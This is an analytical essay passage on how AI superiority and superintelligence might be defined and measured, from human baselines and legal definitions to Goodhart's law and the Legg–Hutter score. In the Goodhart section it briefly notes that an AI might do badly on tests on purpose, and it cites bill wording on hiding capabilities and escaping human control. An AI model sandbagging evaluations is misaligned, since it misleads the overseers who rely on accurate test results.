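Superiority would be impossible if the list of tasks included every conceivable problem. Goldfeder and colleagues cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method does better than any other on average if all possible problems count equally. Suppose someone sees the binary digits 0, 1, 0 and has to guess the next one. Half of all possible sequences that begin this way continue with 0 and half with 1, so across all of them, a person who expects the pattern to continue will be right as often as one who expects it to break.

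In practice, patterns continue far more often than that. The AI researcher François Chollet, whom Yampolskiy quotes, points out that the problems people meet in this universe are nothing like an even selection of all possible problems. A useful list must therefore leave out most problems or give them very little weight. Genewein and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds the set of all computable tasks too broad could limit it to tasks of "current and future human interest", using either a hard boundary or probabilities. Using probabilities means weighting the tasks again, and a hard boundary requires somebody to predict what people will find interesting.

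The wording of the list can greatly change forecasts. According to *Futures of Intelligence* (2026), the median forecast in a 2023 survey of 1,714 AI researchers was 2047 for machines that can do all tasks, but 2116 for machines that can fully automate all occupations. *Futures of Intelligence* attributes the whole 69-year gap to the choice of definition. But occupations consist largely of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do nearly every job. The size of the gap suggests that many of the researchers had no settled view and were responding to the wording.

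### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, think that researchers should stop using human abilities as the model of generality. They consider the usual view circular because people define generality by what humans can do and then hold up humans as the best example of it. Evolution made walking feel easy and chess feel hard, although chess is much easier for a computer than walking.

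Yampolskiy collects examples of tasks that people seem unable to learn. Programs can use a photograph of someone's retina to estimate their age and predict whether they smoke. People are quite good at finding a short route through a set of cities, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest one. To show that a task is beyond people, Yampolskiy suggests estimating how long an average person would need to learn it and checking whether that exceeds 120 years.

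As an example, LeCun imagines a surgeon cutting an infant's optic nerve, which has about a million fibers, and reconnecting the fibers in a random order. The visual cortex relies on neighboring fibers carrying neighboring parts of the image, so LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. A program that made no assumption about which fibers were neighbors could learn equally well with the fibers in either order.

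These examples are strong evidence that humans can do only a small part of what is possible. They are less useful for deciding whether an AI is superior, because an AI could be far better than humans at reading retinas and scrambled images and still be worse at most things people do.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI) in place of AGI. An SAI could learn to outdo humans at any task humans can do, as well as learn useful tasks they can't do. They would measure progress by how fast a system learns new skills. They expect specialized systems to do best, because a system that learns both protein folding and laundry folding will probably do worse at each than a system specialized for that task.

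This proposal has the advantage of not penalizing an SAI for lacking a skill it could learn in an afternoon. But the definition still depends on a list of tasks. "Any task humans can do" is stricter than Bostrom's "virtually all domains of interest", because it allows no exceptions. The paper's abstract has a looser version, "anything important that we can do", without saying what is important. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave "utility" undefined, because they say their argument doesn't depend on the choice of definition.

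Comparing speed of learning also requires a list of tasks. If one AI learns a language in a day and surgery in a year, while another does the reverse, which one learns faster overall depends on which skill matters more. Goldfeder and colleagues reject OpenAI's definition of AGI because they consider it impossible to assess, since testers would have to keep up with an ever-growing set of tasks. Checking that a system could learn every human task would be difficult for the same reason.

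### Which humans

Yampolskiy imagines a company that unveils a new AI and invites the public to try it. The AI can't multiply 317 by 913 or remember a phone number. The company explains that the AI is human-level, and most people can't do those things either. The excuse is fair if the standard is an ordinary person without pencil and paper.

Burnell and colleagues would compare AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Both groups would get the same instructions and access to tools. In an earlier paper, Morris and colleagues, three of whom also worked on Burnell's, would compare AI systems only with adults who already have the relevant skill. For example, they would test an AI's English writing only against people who are literate and fluent in English.

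The two methods can give very different results. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 adults can read Japanese, and that an AI reads it better than 10 of them. The AI is then at the 50th percentile of people who read Japanese. But it also reads Japanese better than the 980 people who can't read it, so it is at the 99th percentile of the whole sample.

Morris and colleagues define levels of performance by percentile. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists the current names of the top four: competent (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults), expert (90th), exceptional (99th) and superhuman (better than 100 percent of humans). *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the table of levels, which has separate columns for narrow and general systems. Stockfish is superhuman but narrow. A system that is both superhuman and general is called an "artificial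 superintelligence".

A system counts as general at a given level if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks, so it could do worse than people on a large minority of them and still qualify. *Defining AI Agents* reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticize the table for treating generality as yes-or-no. They instead propose five levels, based on the range of tasks a system has mastered. This is more informative, but it requires drawing several boundaries instead of one.

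Testers can't easily confirm that an AI outperforms 100 percent of humans, because they can test only a sample. The best of 1,000 randomly chosen adults will typically be around the top 0.1 percent, so in a population of a billion, about a million people would be better. Burnell and colleagues consider requiring an AI to match the highest score in the sample, but note that the uncertainty of such a maximum is hard to estimate. Chess and Go avoid this problem because rankings and championships identify the strongest players, but most human abilities have nothing similar.

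Beating the most intelligent person is also different from beating the best person at each task. Suppose a chess champion scores 95 for chess and 40 for translation, while a leading translator scores 30 for chess and 95 for translation. An AI that scores 90 for both has a higher average than either, yet it loses to the champion at chess and to the translator at translation. Good's definition requires the AI to win both contests, but a definition that compares overall intelligence may not.

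### Five definitions

Chalmers compares overall intelligence, assuming for simplicity that some measure of it assigns a value to any system. He calls an AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human AI+, and one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse AI++. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts AI progress, defines superintelligence as "much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks". The project measures the AI's lead against the gap between top experts and ordinary professionals. Genewein and colleagues compare an AI with very large groups of people.

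| Definition | Tasks | Whom the AI must beat | By how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers, AI+ | Whatever the overall measure covers | The most intelligent human | Any amount |
| Chalmers, AI++ | Whatever the overall measure covers | The most intelligent human | At least the gap between that human and a mouse |
| Morris and colleagues, superhuman and general | Most cognitive tasks | Every individual | Any amount |
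| AI Futures Project | Virtually all cognitive tasks | The best humans | Much better, relative to the gap between experts and professionals |
| Genewein and colleagues | Virtually all tasks of human interest | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts, working for ten years with 2010 technology | Reliably better, and about ten times faster |

The two definitions that use gaps are more specific about "greatly" than Bostrom was, but they work only if differences between scores are meaningful. On an exam marked out of 100, a typical professional might get 70 and the best expert 98. However intelligent an AI was, it could then beat the expert by at most 2 marks, far less than the 28 marks between the expert and the professional. The comparison with the mouse is a bigger problem, because a mouse would score zero on almost any test that separates one human from another.

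The definitions also treat speed differently. Chalmers stipulates that running a system faster, with no other relevant change, does not make it more intelligent. Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to finish the same work in perhaps a tenth of the time. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* gives a reason to count speed. An AI that thought brilliantly but slowly would lose at activities that partly test speed, such as bullet chess, in which each player has very little time for the whole game.

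### The moving target

People with better tools and textbooks can do more, so the human level rises even if human brains stay the same. Genewein and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and letting it do the work. If people may use every available tool, including the AI they are being compared with, no AI will ever be superior to them, except perhaps in speed, because they can always hand in its answer unchanged.

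Genewein and colleagues limit the human experts to the technology and knowledge available in 2010, so that ten years would not be long enough for them to build a superintelligence first. Even 10,000 experts would do 100,000 years of work between them in that time, while the AI would have about one year to do better. The AI may run as millions of copies, so the comparison is between two groups.

Nobody could run this contest, because it would require tens of thousands of specialists for every task, all willing to give up the tools of the past decade and a half. AI agents have now proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, a question mathematicians had tried to settle for many years, before and after 2010. This is some indirect evidence that AI might beat the imaginary team on that problem. But the mathematicians were not working as one coordinated group,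 and success at one problem is weak evidence about virtually all tasks.

A fixed date also changes the question. A historian asking whether machines have overtaken the unaided human mind could use 2010, or any other date before modern AI. Someone worried about losing control of an AI needs to know whether it could defeat people who have today's tools, including other AI systems. An AI that surpasses the people of 2010 might still be unable to do that.

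Genewein and colleagues also consider a definition that needs no date, under which an AI is a superintelligence if adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. They call this "human obsolescence" and decide against it, partly because it may set a much higher bar. An AI could far outperform every group of humans and still do noticeably better with their help. They also think the name is misleading, because it would still take people to get results they find worthwhile from the AI.

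### Three verdicts on one system

Suppose testers score an AI on 20 cognitive tasks, using a scale with no upper limit. Ten are research projects that a team can divide up. Eight are quick tasks, such as simultaneous interpreting, where a team can do no better than its best member. The AI is weak at the last two.

| | Typical professional | Best individual | Expert team with 2010 technology | The AI |
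|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten research projects | 50 | 80 | 200 | 180 |
| Eight quick tasks | 50 | 80 | 80 | 180 |
| Two weak tasks | 50 | 80 | 80 | 70 |

This AI is a superintelligence by Morris and colleagues' definition, because it beats every individual on most of the tasks (18 of 20). It is a borderline case by the AI Futures Project's definition. It is much better than the best individual on those 18 tasks, since its lead of 100 is more than three times the gap of 30 between that individual and a typical professional, but 18 out of 20 may or may not count as virtually all. It clearly fails Genewein and colleagues' definition, because it loses to the team on 12 tasks.

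An AI could also meet Genewein and colleagues' definition without meeting the AI Futures Project's. Suppose all 20 tasks were quick, and another AI scored 90 on each. It would beat the team every time, and would meet Genewein and colleagues' standard if it was also fast enough. But its lead of 10 over the best individual would be only a third of the gap between that individual and a typical professional, so it would hardly count as much better. On the original tasks, a sufficiently fast AI that scored 300 on each would meet all three definitions.

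## When a chosen measure is more than a stipulation

Defenders of superiority reply that a purpose selects a measure, and that the measure settles who is ahead. But if anyone may choose any measure, it is too easy to call a machine superior. Joseph Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, imagines someone defining intelligence as the time it takes to run 100 metres. The definition is simple and exact, but it would make a horse more intelligent than a person. Nobody would accept it, so some measures must be better than others for reasons other than taste.

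### Replacing a vague concept with an exact one

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the word "explication" for replacing a vague concept with a more exact one. Astronomers did this with "planet" in 2006. They had discovered Eris, an icy object more massive than Pluto, and the everyday word didn't settle whether it was a tenth planet. Their new definition excluded both Eris and Pluto. Carnap thought it made no sense to ask whether such a definition was correct, only whether it was more satisfactory than the alternatives. He suggested four criteria:

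- **Similarity.** People can use the new concept in most cases where they used the old one. Carnap allowed considerable differences, as when zoologists stopped counting whales as fish.
- **Exactness.** The new concept has explicit rules of use that connect it to other well-understood concepts.
- **Fruitfulness.** The new concept helps people to state general laws.
- **Simplicity.** If two candidates are otherwise equally good, the simpler one is better.

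The 100-metre definition fails on similarity. Temperature, Carnap's own example, does well on all four criteria as a replacement for "warmer". Things that feel warmer usually have a higher temperature, thermometers supply exact rules, and temperature appears in simple laws about gases.

One concept may need more than one replacement. Carnap found that people used "probability" both for how strongly the evidence supports a hypothesis and for how often something happens in the long run. He concluded that no broader concept covered both, so it was pointless to argue about which was the real probability. Similarly, some researchers use "more intelligent" for what a mind can already do and others for how quickly it learns, and perhaps neither sense is the real one.

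### Strawson's objection

In 1963 the philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that offering an exact substitute for a concept often just changes the subject. He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart. *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy* (Pinder 2018) gives an example in which a plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Neither seems to be mistaken, but a plate can't be both warm and cold, so apparently it is neither. A thermometer can show the plate's temperature, but the puzzle doesn't arise for temperature, so the reading doesn't explain what was wrong with the argument about warmth.

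Carnap replied to Strawson that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many jobs but too crude for some. A bacteriologist who needs extremely thin slices uses a special cutting machine, and nobody accuses the bacteriologist of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife. Patrick Maher, another defender of explication, pointed out that this comparison doesn't answer Strawson, because the bacteriologist's problem wasn't about pocketknives. Strawson had in mind people puzzled by the ordinary concept itself.

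Maher's own defence is better. Trying to state a question exactly often shows that it was incomplete. For example, someone who asks whether an AI is more intelligent than a doctor has to decide whether the doctor may look things up. Also, if the exact concept has matched the ordinary one in known cases, how it applies to a new case is some evidence of how the ordinary one applies. Finally, we can translate an exact argument back into everyday words and see whether it is still convincing. The appeal to known cases is weakest for AI, because nearly all of them compare people with each other, and a measure that ranks people sensibly may not do the same for machines.

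Explication can also reveal a confusion in the ordinary concept. Suppose a medical test raises the probability that someone has a rare disease from 1 percent to 20 percent. The result confirms the diagnosis in the sense of adding support for it, but not in the sense of making it likely. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the philosopher Carl Hempel showed that several plausible assumptions about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap removed the paradox by showing that some of the assumptions used the first sense of "confirms" and others the second. This is compatible with Strawson's objection, which, according to Pinder, applies only when the exact concept replaces the ordinary one.

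Whether a measure of intelligence changes the subject depends on what someone wanted to know. A laboratory director deciding whether to use an AI for research only needs testers to measure research ability. But someone who wonders whether humans will remain the most intelligent beings on Earth won't learn much from an AI's score of 160 on some index unless they also know how the index relates to what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. Strawson thought that even when a substitute is close to the ordinary concept, most of the clarification comes from explaining how the two are related.

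### How physicists chose a thermometer

People knew that boiling water was hotter than bathwater long before anyone could measure temperature. Early instruments called thermoscopes could show that one thing was hotter than another, but not by how much. *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement* (2011) credits the chemist Joseph Black's work around 1760 with making it possible to distinguish thermoscopes from true thermometers.

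To make a thermometer, one can mark the height of a liquid in freezing water and in boiling water, call these marks 0 and 100, and divide the distance between them into equal steps. But thermometers made in this way from different liquids disagree between the two marks. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book of that name by the philosopher Hasok Chang, gives these readings in degrees Celsius:

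| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

To find out which liquid gives the right temperature, one would have to know how much each expands as the temperature rises, and finding that out already requires a way to measure temperature.

In 1772 the scientist Jean-André De Luc tried to avoid this circularity by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, which should produce a temperature halfway between them. On his scale, water boiled at 80 degrees, so the mixture should have been at 40. A mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol one 33.7 and a water one 19.2, so mercury seemed the most accurate. But De Luc had assumed that it always takes the same amount of heat to warm water by one degree. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixture was really hotter than De Luc had calculated, while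 René-Just Haüy's implied that it was colder.

In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault set these theories aside and checked only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers disagreed. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5 and one made of ordinary glass read 354. Air thermometers containing air at different densities agreed to within about 0.3 degrees. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* notes that Regnault had shown the air thermometer was more consistent than its rivals, but hadn't proved it correct.

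This history is encouraging for anyone who wants to measure intelligence. People could rank an adult's intelligence above a newborn's before any tests existed, but the tests they later invented disagree, and nobody has an independent standard for choosing between them. Physicists were once in the same position with temperature, and they ended up with a measure that is much more than a stipulation.

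But thermometers differed less than intelligence tests do. The three liquids gave different figures for how much hotter one bath was than another, but they ranked the baths in the same order, except near water's freezing point, where water shrinks slightly as it warms. Intelligence tests can give different answers about who is ahead, as abstract puzzles and hard science questions often do when people are compared with AI systems. Heat also flows from a hotter object to a colder one when they touch, so which one is hotter doesn't depend on the thermometer. The nearest equivalent for minds is a direct contest, which works for chess but not for most kinds of thinking.

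Regnault was also lucky that his method favoured one instrument. NYU raises the possibility that several types of thermometer could each have given consistent readings but disagreed with one another, in which case he could not have used his method to choose between them. Intelligence tests are in roughly this situation. A reliable test gives the same person similar scores on different days, but two reliable tests may rank the same two people differently.

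### Intelligence as what the tests test

One response, proposed by the psychologist Edwin Boring in 1923, is to define intelligence in the scientific sense as simply what the tests test. Akbay, in *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, explains that Boring meant this seriously. Critics had complained that fast-paced tests were unfair to people who solve problems slowly but carefully. Boring compared these people to cars that have to climb a hill in low gear. They reach the top eventually but have less power, and if their ride is smoother, that is a different ability from the one the tests measure.

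Boring's proposal is a form of operationalism, the view that a concept means no more than the procedure for measuring it. This view makes a claim of superiority easy to check but nearly empty. If it were true of temperature, mercury and alcohol thermometers would measure different quantities and could never disagree. If each test defines its own kind of intelligence, an AI that beats everyone on one test is superior only in that test's sense, and no test can be a bad measure of intelligence. Few people who use IQ tests could accept this. Akbay cites Ned Block and Gerald Dworkin's complaint that psychologists wanted both to define intelligence through the tests and to treat the scores as measurements of something real.

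For a score to mean more than this, researchers need evidence of construct validity, meaning that the test measures what its makers claim. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl described the idea in 1955. Researchers start with a theory of how an ability relates to other things, then check whether the scores match the theory's predictions. Suppose a test is meant to measure how well an AI can plan. Its scores should be similar to those from planning tests in different formats, and they should predict how well the AI runs a real project. They should fall when the plans get longer, but not when the testers change the names in the questions. If changing the names does affect the scores, the test is partly measuring something else, just as the readings of mercury thermometers depended partly on their glass.

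Akbay argues that IQ research never developed a theory good enough for this. Lewis Terman, who adapted the first IQ test for use in America, chose questions so that the scores would roughly follow a bell curve. In a 1937 revision, he and Maud Merrill removed questions that seemed unfair to one sex, and they judged the new test by how well it agreed with the old one. David Wechsler, who designed a rival test, noticed that it was circular to check the original test against progress at school, since the test was supposed to replace teachers' subjective opinions. But he went on to use the same kinds of evidence. In thermometry, by contrast, better instruments led to better theories, which led to better instruments.

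Defenders of IQ tests can answer that the scores predict success outside the tests. Akbay thinks this evidence is less independent than it looks, because school exams have similar content and getting a good job depends on schooling. He cites a correlation of only about 0.2 between IQ scores and job performance, although other researchers' estimates are considerably higher. AI benchmarks could have the same problem if researchers check new ones mainly against old ones. Better evidence would be success at something that isn't a test, such as solving a problem whose answer nobody knew when developers trained the system.

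### Choosing what to value

Even a valid test measures something that somebody thought was worth measuring. *Unsocial Intelligence* describes intelligence as a "thick" concept, meaning that calling someone intelligent both describes and praises them. "Healthy" is another example. The paper argues that definitions of AGI therefore always depend on choices about what is valuable, and that people often present these choices as purely technical.

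The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed measuring progress by the fraction of people's jobs that machines could do acceptably, which leaves out unpaid work such as raising one's own children. Steve Wozniak, a founder of Apple, proposed a test in which a machine must enter an ordinary American home and make coffee, so a system without a body would fail. Many researchers define intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. That definition gives a machine no credit for recognizing that its goal is foolish. In 2023 two prominent researchers wrote that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. They acknowledged that the models were weak at arithmetic and at sticking to the facts, but didn't explain why those abilities were less important.

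Definitions that seem neutral also involve choices. Morris and colleagues wanted their levels of AGI to provide a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. *Unsocial Intelligence* points out that the best standard for assessing risks may not be the best one for measuring progress, and that choosing a standard for risks requires deciding which risks matter most.

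The paper recommends that definitions be contextual and participatory. A contextual definition judges a system by how it performs in a real social setting, not only on a standardized test. A participatory one gives the people AI will affect a say in what counts as intelligence. The paper argues that it isn't enough for experts to be open about their values, because most people lack the specialist knowledge to work out the alternatives. One possible remedy is a citizens' assembly, in which a selected group of ordinary people debates an issue.

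The paper acknowledges some of the disadvantages. Performance in context is hard to measure and to compare across settings, so an AI that does well in a hospital and badly in a school may have no overall level. Participatory methods also have limitations, and experts are still indispensable.

Another, more basic reply is that a comparison can depend on what people care about and still be true. A citizens' assembly could decide that comforting patients should count as much as proving theorems, but it couldn't decide how well an AI does either. This reply is convincing for theorems but less so for comfort, because the assembly would probably also have to help decide what good comfort is.

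### Definitions in contracts and laws

People who write contracts and laws have to commit to a measure. OpenAI's public definition of AGI refers to economically valuable work, but as the programmer Simon Willison points out, a contract that depends on AGI needs a more concrete definition. The definition mattered in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft because, according to heise online's *General artificial intelligence*, Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI.

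The reported threshold of about $100 billion in profits was the maximum that OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to receive. It suited the contract because Microsoft wouldn't lose access until OpenAI could pay those investors in full, but it is hopeless as an explication of intelligence. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* notes that OpenAI didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, so by this standard AGI was probably many years away, however intelligent the systems became.

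The threshold is also less exact than it looks. The systems only had to have "the ability to generate" the profits, which is harder for accountants to check than profits already made. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that a panel of experts would verify any claim by OpenAI to have achieved AGI, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. The experts would then have to choose a measure. By April 2026 Willison was calling the AGI clause "now-deceased".

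US lawmakers have also proposed definitions. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill to set up a federal testing programme. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a plan to ban superintelligence, which they summarized in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

| Term | Main wording | What depends on it |
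|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal's "artificial superintelligence" | Can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks", operate autonomously for long periods, and potentially modify itself in ways that escape human control | What the testing programme studies and reports on |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's "advanced artificial intelligence system" | Training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Whether a developer must take part, with fines of at least $1 million a day |
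| Sanders and Casar's "artificial superintelligence" | Can match or exceed humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or can "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity" | Whether the system is illegal, with up to 20 years in prison |

Bostrom's superintelligence greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains, but both of these proposals count a system as superintelligent if it matches humans in many. Most researchers would call such a system AGI. Sanders and Casar's wording might cover systems already on sale, if the four researchers who wrote in *Nature* were right that AI already has human-level intelligence. The press release from Sanders's office sets a different standard, that systems "surpass human intelligence".

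A low bar makes sense for a ban, because lawmakers who want to prevent superintelligence have to act before anyone builds it. But people who could go to prison need to know what is illegal, and "a broad range" is too vague for that. The bill itself may be more precise than the summary, but Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that Sanders and Casar had not yet released its full text.

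Hawley and Blumenthal avoided this problem by using the vague definition only to describe what the programme should study. Developers' duties depend on computing power, which is much easier to check but is a crude guide to ability. A poorly designed system could exceed the limit while a more capable and efficient one stayed below it. The bill would let the Secretary of Energy propose a better definition, which would take effect only if Congress approved it.

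### Shifting standards and Goodhart's law

People sometimes change a standard after a machine meets it. The Turing test, which the computer pioneer Alan Turing proposed in 1950, requires a machine to pass for human in a typed conversation. Scientific American reports that hardly anyone noticed when OpenAI's GPT-4.5 decisively passed it in 2025. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that whenever machines gain an ability that once seemed uniquely human, people protect their special status by deciding that the ability was never real intelligence.

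Hofstadter may be right about some people, but there can be good reasons to abandon a test after a machine passes it. A person who can discuss science fluently can nearly always do many other things, so conversation is good evidence of general ability in people. If a machine can converse just as well but fails at simple tasks, conversation is weaker evidence than we thought. Critics can show that they aren't just protecting human pride by saying in advance what result would convince them.

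A test can also become less useful because of Goodhart's law, as the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified did. A score depends partly on the ability being tested and partly on skills that are useful only for that test. Suppose two AIs have true abilities of 60 and 70, and familiarity with the type of question adds 2 points to each score. Their scores of 62 and 72 put them in the right order. If the weaker AI's developer then trains it on similar questions, and this adds another 12 points, the weaker AI wins by 74 to 72, although its ability hasn't changed.

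Measures can also influence what people value. *Unsocial Intelligence* cites research on university rankings and grain grades showing that organizations gradually came to treat the standard as part of what quality meant. If enough companies train their systems for the same benchmarks, "intelligent" could slowly come to mean "good at those benchmarks", which would make Boring's definition true.

A company that wants customers will try to get high scores, but if the law bans systems that match humans, it will prefer a score just below the human level. If the legal threshold is 10²⁶ operations, the company can stop training just before reaching it. An AI might also do badly on tests on purpose, and Hawley and Blumenthal's bill lists "hiding its true capabilities" as a kind of deception that the testing programme should look for.

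### Conditions for a good measure

A measure that compares AI with people is more than a stipulation if it largely meets these conditions:

- It gives the ordinary answer in clear cases. It doesn't rank a racehorse above its jockey, or a pocket calculator above everyone.
- The people who choose it explain whose purpose it serves, and they specify the tasks, the weighting and the human baseline before they see any results.
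- Changes that shouldn't matter, such as using different names in the questions, have little effect on the scores.
- Differently designed tests of the same abilities agree about who is ahead.
- The scores predict success outside the test, both for people and for AI systems.
- Developers can't raise a system's score much without also improving the abilities that the test is supposed to measure.

These conditions can conflict. Keeping the questions secret makes it harder to train for them, but also prevents the public from checking whether they are fair. Running a clinic for a month would be a more realistic test than a written exam, but no two months are alike, so it would be much harder to give a person and an AI the same test.

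## A measure over all computable tasks

The measures discussed so far all depend on somebody's choice of tasks. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid that choice by including every task a computer could set and weighting them with a mathematical formula. They first collected experts' definitions of intelligence and condensed them into an "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then expressed each part of that phrase mathematically. The result is usually called the Legg–Hutter score.

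### Building the score

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program, a dog or a person pressing buttons. An environment is whatever responds to each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, but the environment can attach rewards to anything, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle. Animal trainers also use rewards to set tasks, because they can't explain a trick to a dog in words.

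In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. Suppose a correct guess earns a reward of 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. If the coins are fair, an agent that always guesses one head will be right half the time and can expect a total reward of 0.5. An agent that always guesses two heads can expect 0.25. If the coins are heavily biased towards heads, an agent that notices this and switches to guessing two heads will do better than an agent that keeps guessing one.

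Which agent earns more total reward can depend on when the counting stops. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another spends 80 rounds exploring, earns only 0.2 a round, and then earns 1 a round after that. The first agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 rounds, but the second is ahead from round 641 onwards. Legg and Hutter didn't want to choose a cutoff, so they allow only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Each environment then has its own balance between early and late rewards, and an agent has to cope with all of them.

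There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. If each had the same positive weight, the weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, and they measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, but a trillion random digits almost certainly have no description much shorter than the digits themselves. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. The score, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is:

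Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, K(μ) is the environment's complexity and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in it. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward stays within the limit. One agent is more intelligent than another if its score is higher, so any two agents can be compared without choosing a human baseline.

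### Why simplicity, and what comes out on top

Legg and Hutter justify the weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 on an intelligence test should answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, but its next number is 58, which hardly anyone would call the intelligent answer. An agent in an unfamiliar environment constantly has to choose between patterns that fit what it has seen so far, and a score that favours simple environments rewards agents for expecting simple patterns.

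Intelligent behavior can fail in a particular case. Legg and Hutter imagine a stranger who lays out twenty $10 notes and points to them one by one, asking "Yes or No?" He hands over the note if the player says yes and keeps it if the player says no. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player will be saying yes, but the stranger has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says yes to that note. A player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Intelligence therefore can't mean success in every environment, so Legg and Hutter look at average success.

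They argue that the score ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random gets a low score. So does Deep Blue, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and it can do nothing in the others. A basic learning program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher than Deep Blue, and higher still if it can remember its last two actions instead of one. Looking ahead also raises the score. Suppose that on a playground slide, resting at the bottom earns a small reward, climbing earns none, and sliding down earns sixteen times what resting would have. A program that considers only its next reward would rest instead of climbing.

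AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment it could be in, gives the simpler ones higher probability, rules out those that conflict with what it has observed, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward over the whole future. Nobody can build AIXI, because finding the shortest program for something would require knowing which shorter programs eventually produce an answer and which run forever, and no general method can determine that. For the same reason, nobody can calculate the score.

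This ranking omits humans, so a measure intended for comparing people with machines was introduced without any evidence of how people would score on it. Legg and Hutter point out that much of the brain is specialized for handling information from human senses, and they leave open whether people would score much higher than some learning programs.

### Changing the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In a language with a built-in command for chess, a chess program could be a single word. Defining Kolmogorov complexity therefore requires a reference machine, an idealized computer in whose language every program is written.

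Suppose there are only two environments, and two agents earn these rewards in them. On one reference machine, the first environment has a complexity of 1 bit and the second has a complexity of 3 bits, so their weights are 1/2 and 1/8. On another machine, the complexities are swapped.

| | Reward in first environment | Reward in second environment | Score if the first is simpler | Score if the second is simpler |
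|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.475 | 0.2125 |
| Agent B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4125 | 0.525 |

Agent A is more intelligent on the first machine and agent B on the second, although neither has changed.

The choice of machine used to measure Kolmogorov complexity can greatly change an environment's weight in the score. Any machine can run another's programs with a translator, so switching machines adds at most the translator's length to the complexity. The usual defence of Kolmogorov complexity is that this addition hardly matters, and an extra 20 bits is indeed trivial for a file of a million bits. But the score depends on 2 raised to the power of the complexity, so 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. In the table, a difference of two bits reversed the order.

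Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that a different machine could change the ranking, but they still described their measure as objective. In 2015, Leike and the same Hutter called the score "entirely subjective" in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*.

Their simplest proof uses an environment designed to make AIXI fail. It gives no reward, ever, to an agent whose first action is the one AIXI would take, and full reward forever after any other first action. In their version of the score, a suitable choice of machine can give this environment 99.9 percent of the weight. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999, so the score depends almost entirely on an arbitrary choice of first action.

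AIXI also uses a reference machine to decide which environments are probable, and a bad choice of machine can make it perform very badly. Leike and Hutter describe a "dogmatic" machine that makes AIXI start out almost certain that departing from some fixed routine will end all reward forever. AIXI follows the routine as long as it expects even a small reward from doing so, so it never learns that departing from it would not end reward. Its score, measured on an ordinary machine, can then be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. Any program, even one that does nothing, can also score arbitrarily close to the highest possible if the machine used to measure it is chosen to suit it.

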